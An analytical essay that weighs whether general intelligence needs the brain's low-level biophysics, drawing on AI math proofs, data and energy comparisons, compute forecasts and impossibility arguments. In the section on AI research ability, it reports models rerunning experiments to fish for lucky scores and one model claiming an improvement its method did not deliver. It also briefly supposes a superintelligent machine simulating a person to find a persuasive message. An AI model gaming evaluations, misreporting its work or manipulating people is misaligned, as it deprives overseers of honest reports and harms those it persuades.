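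Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, each between −1 and 1. Each neuron could represent one quantity, or one neuron could represent the sum and the other the difference, both divided by √2 to keep the signals equally strong. Both arrangements would use the same energy if activity could be negative, but it can't, so each neuron needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its lowest value at zero. That baseline is 1 if each neuron represents one quantity. If the neurons represent the sum and difference, either can fall to −2/√2, so the baseline has to be about 1.41, and the neurons fire 41% more on average. A network that saves energy will therefore represent each quantity with a separate neuron.

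The result depends on the task, since sharing could be more efficient if the two quantities were never extreme at the same moment. Whittington and Dorrell use this kind of reasoning to explain why the brain has specialised cells, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. They also describe networks that learned to track their position from their own movements and arrived at the same mechanism that researchers have found in flies and in the mammalian entorhinal cortex.

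Engineers can easily add both constraints to a digital network. A function that turns negative numbers into zero prevents negative activity, and a penalty on large activity stands in for energy use. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that ion channels, spikes, dendrites and glia have less influence than these constraints on which algorithm the brain uses. They compare such details to the chemical treatment of silicon in a computer, which is vital to the chip but doesn't determine which programs it can run.

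They offer that list reluctantly and call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they accept that vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm, needs much more work. They also leave aside how synapses learn. Even if they are right, the brain might still need dendrites to run its algorithm. Their view would mainly count against the idea that a machine must copy dendrites to run the same algorithm.

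### Did the networks borrow their intelligence?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so perhaps living brains did the hard part. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) accepts that the recent AI proofs are a real achievement, but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

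The Navier–Stokes proof supports this. OpenAI staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. When about 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later the staff used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

People had also been making progress on these equations. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, saw that the outside force might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge developed that approach with help from Anthropic's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It thinks data derived from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

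Human direction explains less of the 3-SAT result, where Claude found the core algorithm without help, although it had learned from human mathematics. There is also some evidence that these systems do best by extending known methods. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says of another proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

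Some famous problems may also be easier than their reputations suggest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard. This could partly explain the 3-SAT case, since researchers who believed the hypothesis had little reason to look for an algorithm that would refute it. It is a less convincing explanation for Navier–Stokes, which carried a million-dollar prize.

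The claim that low-level dynamics are strictly necessary still fails, because it is about what a system has to contain, and a network trained on human text has no ion channels. People also learn most of what they know from others, and nobody raised without language or teachers would have settled the Navier–Stokes problem either. If Feng and Du's complaint that AI only recombines its training data applies to these proofs, it probably applies to most of what mathematicians publish.

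The objection does support a different claim, that brains had to come first because only they could have produced the knowledge that the networks learned from. Games are a partial counterexample. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from only the rules, by playing against itself, and then beat the strongest programs in all three. Games suit this kind of learning because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics has a similar advantage now that computers can check proofs, but most of what people learn can't be checked automatically.

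One test of the claim would be to train a model only on texts written before 1900 and see whether it could discover relativity when given the later experimental results. A more extreme version would give a network only a proof checker and some axioms. If it developed interesting mathematics, human text would have been a shortcut. Repeated failures would suggest that machines need something from people, but they wouldn't be evidence that the reason lies in neurons.

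### Are a few abilities enough?

Mathematics is a small part of what people can do. OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts covered 372 open problems, but even in mathematics, the system behind it solved less than 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). People hadn't solved those problems either, so the low rate isn't evidence that the system is less able than people.

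P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in December. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he believes that solving it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

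High scores might also miss part of what mathematicians do. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's own manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. Within days of the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof. The computer checks are evidence of the ability to find a proof, but not of the separate ability to make it clear to other people.

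Critics can always name another ability that machines lack. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each achievement and promise to reconsider after the next. The complaint is fair when people keep changing the test, but general intelligence requires breadth, so someone who named a missing ability in advance can reasonably keep asking about it.

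In 2023, Heninger expected machines to have trouble with creativity that adds new options, with completely novel situations, and with choosing their own goals. A new algorithm for 3-SAT is a strong counterexample to the first expectation, at least in mathematics. The expectation about novel situations is harder to judge, because an open problem is new but comes with a large literature of related work. Machines still have weaknesses in open-ended research and in learning from little experience.

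The proofs provide almost no evidence about the third, since people chose the Navier–Stokes problem and decided when to put more agents on it. A better test would be to give a system a year and a budget but no assignment, and see whether it found something worth working on.

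## Do the remaining gaps in data and energy point to missing biophysics?

The systems that proved these theorems trained on far more text than any mathematician could read, in data centres that draw about a million times as much power as a brain. If living neurons have something valuable that digital networks lack, it might show up as a gap like this, where a machine can do the task but needs much more data or energy than a person.

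Other things could cause the same gaps, and each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing biophysics | The gaps stay open until someone adds the missing detail, or an equivalent |
| Evolved starting knowledge | Networks that start with the right biases need much less data |
| Richer experience | Networks trained only on text do worst on meaning and the physical world, and catch up if they can also see and act |
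| Better algorithms | New training methods narrow the gaps with the same data and chips |
| Separate memory and processing | Chips that keep memory next to the processing units use much less energy, even without spikes or chemistry |

More than one of these explanations may be true. A better algorithm might be one that the brain runs in its dendrites. In that case, a machine would need only the algorithm, even though the brain would need dendrites to run it.

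### Words heard and words read

A child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). Estimates for age 13 range from 50 million to a billion. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), the physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli uses round figures of 100 million words for a person and ten trillion for a large language model. The model's total is 100,000 times larger, and a person would need about 240,000 years to read it.

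These figures show how much text a model gets, which may be more than it needs for any one ability. Grammar is easier to compare. BLiMP, a widely used test, pairs sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 90%.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a model with 160 million parameters scored 74% after training on about 300 billion tokens, which it estimates is a thousand to ten thousand times as much language as a child receives. But other models have reached about the same score with far less text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed models trained on amounts of text similar to what a child receives, and one based on GPT-2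 scored 75% with 100 million words.

A better training method helped more. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, scored 86% with 100 million words and 81% with 10 million. It won the 2024 edition of BabyLM, an annual contest for models trained on at most 10 or 100 million words. The comparison with children still favors the models, because they usually go through their text three to ten times, and about a third of GPT-BERT's text came from a collection written by a larger language model.

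*Once Upon a Time* (2025) reports that the most promising gains in the early contests came from changes in network design and training objective. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track changed which words the model had to guess as training went on.

In September 2026, a model developed by an autonomous AI research system narrowly held the top score in that track, with 42.25 points against 41.80 for the best model from another team. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that the system restated passages more briefly to fit more content into the word limit. It also hid more of the nearby clues, so the model had to use information from earlier in the text. None of these methods adds biological detail, so they support the explanation based on better algorithms.

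The models still do much worse than children on harder grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on child-sized data tend to follow simpler rules based on word order, and that GPT-2 hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever amount of text it was trained on, up to 50 million words. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

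Noam Chomsky's explanation is that children are born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models neither prove nor refute this. Even if Chomsky is right, a machine could get a similar head start. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a network on many small artificial languages, after which it could learn new ones from a few examples. This training happened entirely in software, and evolution might have done something comparable for children.

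The models are also weak on meaning and the physical world, as the richer-experience explanation predicts. The ten leading models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of videos of the lives of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, their grammar improved at an acceptable rate, but their grasp of meaning and the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text. A transcript of "put it in there" doesn't show what "it" and "there" refer to. The recordings are also incomplete. The dataset in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pools several children's recordings and still has only 4.67 million words.

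Ganguli doubts that sensory experience explains everything, because it is hard to see how watching more scenes and objects would have helped anyone discover relativity. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently. He puts more weight on teaching and on children choosing what to explore. If adults taught a child only by reading out random sentences from the internet and revealing the next word, he writes, the child would learn nothing meaningful. But neither putting simpler text first nor using more speech addressed to children has consistently helped the models in BabyLM. This doesn't rule out Ganguli's explanation, because a model reading a fixed text can't ask questions or try things out as a child can.

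Children get faster at learning words as they gain experience, but *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found no such acceleration in language models, even those trained on speech to children. A special kind of synapse might make every word easier to learn, but it wouldn't by itself explain why later words are easier than earlier ones. The acceleration would fit better with children learning how to learn, or with changes in the brain as it matures.

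### Learning after training

Companies usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, though the model can still use information in the text it is reading, including its own notes. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) takes 0.1% to 1% as much computation as the original training. Fine-tuning also makes the model forget some of its general knowledge. People adjust within seconds, consolidate new learning during sleep, and improve skills over months while carrying on with their lives.

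In late 2026 this gap narrowed on at least one test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play the same board game ten times. Benjamin Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, and that they improved almost as much as people did. The other models were also digital, so a lack of living neurons can't explain why these three improved more.

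Forgetting has also become easier to limit. When Yang and colleagues trained their model to make more use of context, they also trained it to keep its old predictions on ordinary text. The two versions they trained this way from the same starting model both did better overall than one that continued its usual training. They warn that a model can recover its old score on familiar examples without being able to apply the skill to new ones, so tests of forgetting need new examples.

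Ten plays of a board game involve much less learning than a lifetime does, and Yang and colleagues' method needs ordinary text for rehearsal. The biophysical explanation would be more convincing if models kept forgetting over months of varied work, however people trained them, and stopped forgetting when someone added a cellular mechanism.

### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

Two studies from October 2026 give very different impressions of how well AI does AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training.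 Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the baseline. If the expert reached a score in 40 hours of GPU time and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

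Part of the disagreement is about novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the human submissions did either. About 20% of them tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% modified one. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about invention in either humans or machines. Owen and Bye's test requires invention, but it compares the models with a method that people already knew had worked. Many human researchers would also fail to match a successful paper in one attempt.

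The models' mistakes look like bad research habits, which training might change, and don't obviously point to missing biophysics. In TasteVal, the best human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. In Owen and Bye's study, both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a lucky score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the human paper during training but still didn't match its result, so the models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them.

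The gap has narrowed quickly on the skills that TasteVal measures. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, although the quality of final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. But the tasks give clear feedback that real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

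Other tests show weaknesses in choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to those in the papers but matched the concrete approaches much less well. In *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score across 45 research tasks. The best possible score can mean no errors, which people might not achieve either, so this result doesn't measure how far the model is behind people.

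### Twenty watts

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large language model can take tens of megawatts. Watts measure the rate of energy use, so a fair comparison also has to consider how long each runs and how much it gets done.

A 20-megawatt cluster that trained a model for 100 days would use 48 million kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, so by this estimate, one training run takes as much energy as nearly 14,000 brains use over that period. The gap is large, but millions of people can then use copies of the trained model, while every human brain has to learn from the beginning.

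The energy gap is much smaller when the model is in use. Olin-Ammentorp notes that people converse at 100 to 300 words per minute and that models typically split a word into about two tokens. A brain running on 20 watts therefore uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on an ordinary graphics chip use a similar amount or less. However, the comparison included any model that scored at least as well as GPT-2, which is far below human ability. The brain also handles vision and balance and monitors the surroundings during a conversation, while a language model receives text that a person has already prepared.

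The Navier–Stokes proof makes a better comparison because it was a harder task. The agents that found it wrote about 130 billion tokens. At 4 joules per token, that is about 140,000 kilowatt-hours, or $14,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A mathematician's brain uses about 7,000 kilowatt-hours in a 40-year career, so the proof would have taken as much energy as 20 mathematicians' brains use in their careers. Large models may use much more than 4 joules per token, and the estimate leaves out training. But even ten times as much energy would cost only about $140,000, and mathematicians had already worked on the problem for about 90 years.

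Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy used by single operations, and estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The paper gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but the result requires about 500 trillion. With the more common figure of 100 trillion synapses, the estimate falls to 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The brain therefore has little or no advantage here if one synaptic event does no more than one such operation, but the advantage is a hundred times larger if dendrites and chemistry make each event equivalent to a hundred operations.

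### Chirimuuta's resource argument

Chirimuuta's case against human-like general intelligence on digital hardware rests on the brain's efficiency. It has five steps:

1. Evolution had to make brains thrifty. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and run, and an animal has to get that energy from food.
2. The thriftiest way to signal is to exploit properties that the material already has. In the brain, cheap local chemical reactions do most of the signalling. Spikes cost more, and the brain uses them for signals that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time.
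3. A system that can easily move to a very different material can't exploit most of its own material's properties. A computer uses only two voltage ranges in each transistor, and it spends extra energy on things like fans to stop other properties from interfering.
4. Evolution couldn't afford this waste, so the brain's functions depend on many particular properties of living cells.
5. Copying those functions in another material is therefore prohibitively expensive.

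Chirimuuta illustrates the saving by imagining a forearm used to send signals. It carries one bit if it can only be up or down, and four bits if the person watching can distinguish 16 angles. But a code based on those angles is harder to transfer to an object that doesn't bend.

She also cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), which showed that analog circuits can in principle use much less energy and far fewer components than digital ones. But digital circuits are much better at keeping out noise. Halving the noise in an analog signal typically takes four times the power, while a digital circuit can double its precision by adding one bit. Going from 4 bits to 8 would therefore take about 256 times the power in the analog circuit, but only about four times the circuitry in a digital multiplier. Synapses seem to store fewer than five bits, so brains operate in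 the range where analog methods are most competitive. However, digital networks can also save energy by using 4-bit numbers.

The philosopher Paul Thagard had already made a related argument in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). Even if thinking is a computation that any suitable material could carry out in theory, materials other than the brain's might need too much energy to do it in practice.

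Evolution plausibly kept brains energy-efficient by using whatever cells could already do. The last step of the argument is weak because a process can take little energy in cells and only a moderate amount in silicon. Chirimuuta suggests estimating how much computation it would take to simulate a neural circuit's chemical and electrical signals, but she doesn't give a figure. Without one, her argument shows that a silicon copy would be less efficient, but not that it would be impractical.

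### Is silicon too expensive?

An animal has to run its brain on the food it can find, but a company can build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, or 50 million times as much power as a brain. A digital system could be a million times less efficient than a brain and still use only 20 megawatts.

The compact model neuron of Spieler and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the hardware needed to simulate the brain's electrical signalling, including in its dendrites. At that model's size per connection, a whole brain would need about 630 trillion parameters. If a computer used each parameter once every millisecond, about 600 H100 chips could do the arithmetic, but they couldn't read the parameters from memory fast enough. Each chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so at one byte per parameter, the computer would need almost 190,000 chips. They would draw about 130 megawatts, which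 is expensive but within reach of the largest AI companies.

This estimate leaves out learning, glia and most of the chemistry, which Chirimuuta considers the hardest part to simulate. It still suggests that dendrites alone don't make copying the brain impractical, and that moving numbers between memory and processors can use far more energy than the arithmetic. A synapse avoids this because it stores its strength where it uses it, and engineers can design chips that do something similar.

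IBM's NorthPole chip is a good test of this explanation. It keeps all its memory on the chip, close to the processing units. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported in 2023 that it processed 25 times as many images per joule on a standard image-recognition task as a graphics chip made with comparable technology. NorthPole is digital and doesn't use spikes, so this improvement didn't come from copying the biophysics of neurons.

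Other neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain, also imitate spikes. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. About 780 such machines would have as many synapses as a human brain but would draw up to 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much power as a brain. Copying spikes in silicon is therefore far from enough to match the brain's efficiency. The missing chemistry might be part of the reason, as Chirimuuta thinks, but so might the speed and reliability of the chips' digital circuits.

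Chirimuuta reports that some researchers are going further, using organic materials that contain structures like ion channels. If biological detail saves energy, hardware should become more efficient as it copies more of that detail. So far, organic artificial synapses and neurons often need little power, but they tend to be slow, variable and unreliable.

For anyone deciding whether to use a machine, the total cost matters more than the energy alone. In TasteVal, an attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. These figures leave out the cost of training the model and educating the expert. They show that a machine can do demanding intellectual work affordably without copying a brain, but they don't refute Chirimuuta's claim about human-like intelligence, which includes consciousness and understanding.

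Ganguli agrees with Chirimuuta that digital computing wastes energy. He blames its reliance on extremely fast and reliable switching, whereas the brain computes with slow, unreliable steps that are just good enough for survival. He differs from Chirimuuta in thinking that engineers could go from megawatts to watts by building analog hardware that computes as the brain does. If he is right, hardware made of non-living materials could close the energy gap.

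## What follows for forecasts of AI's limits?

Low-level dynamics might affect three forecasts: whether a digital system can be generally intelligent, how much computing it would need, and whether anyone can copy a particular person's brain or predict what that person will do. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. For example, even if brains are very hard to copy, a machine that doesn't copy one might still be generally intelligent.

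### Predicting one person

Chaos is mainly an obstacle to copying a brain or predicting its activity. Even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original, though it could be just as intelligent. AI Impacts estimates that the match would last no more than about a second where the activity is chaotic.

AI Impacts uses three games to explain how chaos limits skill. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, the best computer has been better than the best human since 1997, so people clearly hadn't reached the highest possible level of skill. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead because the ball's path is chaotic. A more intelligent player would mostly have to rely on faster reactions or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

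Some people worry that a superintelligent machine could simulate a person, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that worked. AI Impacts thinks chaos makes this less likely to succeed. It suggests that beyond the first second, rules of thumb might predict a person's behavior better than a detailed simulation, just as averages from past years predict the weather better than a model does for dates far enough ahead. However, advertisers and politicians already persuade people using rules of thumb, so machines may still be able to persuade people without detailed predictions.

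AI Impacts also argues that people who believe in artificial general intelligence mainly because a computer could emulate a brain should become less confident when emulation looks harder. This argument is sound, but it matters less now that digital systems built in other ways can do expert work.

### How assumed detail changes the estimates

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. One counts what the brain's parts do. If 100 trillion synapses each receive one spike per second, and each spike takes between 1 and 100 operations to model, the total is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. Another scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina.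 The other two use the brain's energy supply and the amount of communication between its cells.

Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for the computing power needed to match the human brain's task performance. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%.

Estimates based on the brain's parts depend mainly on which parts the estimator thinks matter. The table compares figures that AI Impacts collected with the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

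| What the model includes | Operations per second | H100 chips needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ | 100 at most |
| Some nonlinearity inside neurons | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 10 to 10,000 |
| Proteins, microtubules and dendrites | about 10²¹ | 1 million |
| Random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |

A million of these chips would draw about 0.7 gigawatts, which a very large data centre could supply. The chips in the last row would draw about 18,000 times the power output of the Sun. So people's conclusions about emulation will depend on how much of the brain's detail they think matters. It will seem impossible if they think every molecule does, but the computation will seem feasible if they think only neurons and synapses do.

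The last row counts the operations needed to track molecules, which is very different from the amount of computation the brain does. Tracking the molecules in a cup of water would also take an enormous number of operations. Carlsmith's energy method gives a more sensible upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith doubted that matching the brain would take more operations than such limits suggest, though he didn't consider the argument conclusive.

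Some neuroscientists thought it was too early to set any limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), De Schutter said that many common simplifications of neurons lacked solid scientific foundations. For example, he said that only about 20% of spikes trigger transmitter release at synapses, and that nobody knew whether drawing random numbers from a simple distribution would capture this. But he also said that people often confuse how to build AI with which features of the brain produce intelligence, and that AI could probably have very little to do with how the brain works. His doubts therefore make it less certain what emulating a brain would require, but they don't make general intelligence in machines less likely.

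Carlsmith similarly meant his figures to show how much computing would be enough with the right software, and a machine that worked differently from the brain might need less. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, and the chip alone did not provide human abilities. This is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, since he had warned that the right software might be very hard to create and that memory could also be a bottleneck.

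### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used brain-based estimates to predict when companies could afford to train a transformative AI system. Her 2020 forecast combined several guesses about how much computation training would take, including one based on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", the computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Her median date was 2053.

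Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at the forecast in February 2026. Cotra had roughly predicted the boom in data centres, but effective compute grew about 10.7-fold per year, not the 3.6-fold her model implied. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% per year. The later estimate was 200%. She had based her figure mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

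If the gap to be closed is a factor of 10¹², as Astral Codex Ten suggests, and g is the yearly growth factor, closing it takes

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

Starting from 2020, this takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth, which gives 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2032. The full models are more complicated but show a similar effect. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

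The same formula shows how much a mistake about biology would matter. At the faster rate, needing 1,000 times as much computation would delay the result by about three years, and needing a million times as much, by about six. The delays could be longer, because larger networks usually need more training data and growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. Still, dendrites alone would probably delay the result by years, and only a requirement closer to the last row of the table would limit what AI could achieve.

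How fast algorithms improve remains uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate that they improved about threefold per year between 2012 and 2023, but puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold per year. Some forecasters have also stopped basing their estimates on the brain. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the brain-based figures with his own estimates of the computation needed.

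### The argument from complex systems

The strongest claims about AI's limits don't depend on how many chips anyone can buy. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and nervous system in software.
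2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, because it is chaotic, its parts and their interactions keep changing, and it never settles into stable statistics.
4. The human mind and nervous system form a complex system.

Therefore, nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

The third step is plausible if "predict" means predicting exactly what one person will do. But an emulation could be intelligent without predicting the person it emulates, so the second step requires too much. The first step is even harder to defend, because engineers can build a machine that solves problems without modelling the person who used to solve them.

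Landgrebe and Smith argue that the past examples used in machine learning can't represent human behaviour, because people and their circumstances keep changing. This is a real difficulty for machines, but people have to learn from the past too. If changing circumstances made general intelligence impossible for anything that learns from experience, people wouldn't have it either. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that brains cope with change in a way that no program could.

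Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machines would not master human language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was which. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that five minutes of chat isn't mastery, but the result makes it much harder to use conversation as an example of something machines can't do.

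### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give a mathematical proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A string of n binary digits describes each situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program of limited length that chooses a human-like response slightly more often than random guessing would. The method only has to find such a program with a small but non-negligible probability.

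Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this in polynomial time. Their proof uses a second problem, in which someone receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

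Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the labelled examples and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if none did, the second almost certainly would be. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The labelled examples in the hard problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more specific. For instance, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no method can quickly learn every such pattern, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

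Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, which networks learned to do in 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture is darker or lighter than mid-grey.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption, and that nobody can learn to predict an encrypted message without the key. Guerzhoy replies that the problem may become easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave out the key, the problem is impossible but has little to do with intelligence, since another person couldn't predict the message either.

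Guerzhoy doesn't prove that human behaviour is easy to learn. But a learning method can have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, that happens to suit the task. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution gave children the right biases. But engineers can also build biases into networks, so their proof would need to show that engineers could never find good enough ones.

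The proof also can't rule out a machine that handles situations of the size people deal with, because it only concerns how the required time grows with n. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language as well as to cognition as a whole, yet language models already predict the next word of human text far better than chance.

### Does the refuted hypothesis matter?

AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Szeider explains that if the hypothesis is false, every lower bound that assumed it loses its support. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues instead assumes that no polynomial-time method can solve NP-hard problems, even one that uses random numbers and is occasionally wrong. The refutation doesn't disprove that assumption. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, describes exponential hardness as a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, so it can be false while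 NP-hard problems still have no polynomial-time solution.

The new algorithm for 3-SAT is still far from polynomial time. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). With a million variables, that formula gives a number with about 117,000 digits, while n³ is 10¹⁸.

The refutation does weaken van Rooij and colleagues' inference from their theorem that learning to handle situations of human-level complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone doesn't imply this. A method that took n^(log log n) steps would eventually be slower than any polynomial, but with base-2 logarithms it would need only about 9 billion steps at n = 1,000. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard reason to expect NP-hard problems to take far more steps than that, but it can no longer be used.

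### Updating on an achievement

None of these arguments establishes a hard limit, but a forecaster might still think that one is possible. Bayes' theorem shows how much that belief should change when AI does something impressive:

posterior = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the forecaster's initial probability that general intelligence needs low-level neural dynamics that digital machines can't supply. The probability of the achievement is a if those dynamics are necessary and b if they aren't. If p is 30%, a is 5% and b is 60%, the achievement lowers the forecaster's probability that the dynamics are necessary to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.42), or about 3%.

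The value of a isn't zero, because a machine might manage this one achievement and still be unable to become generally intelligent. How large it should be depends on what believers in necessity had ruled out:

| Probability of the achievement if the dynamics are necessary | Posterior probability that they are necessary |
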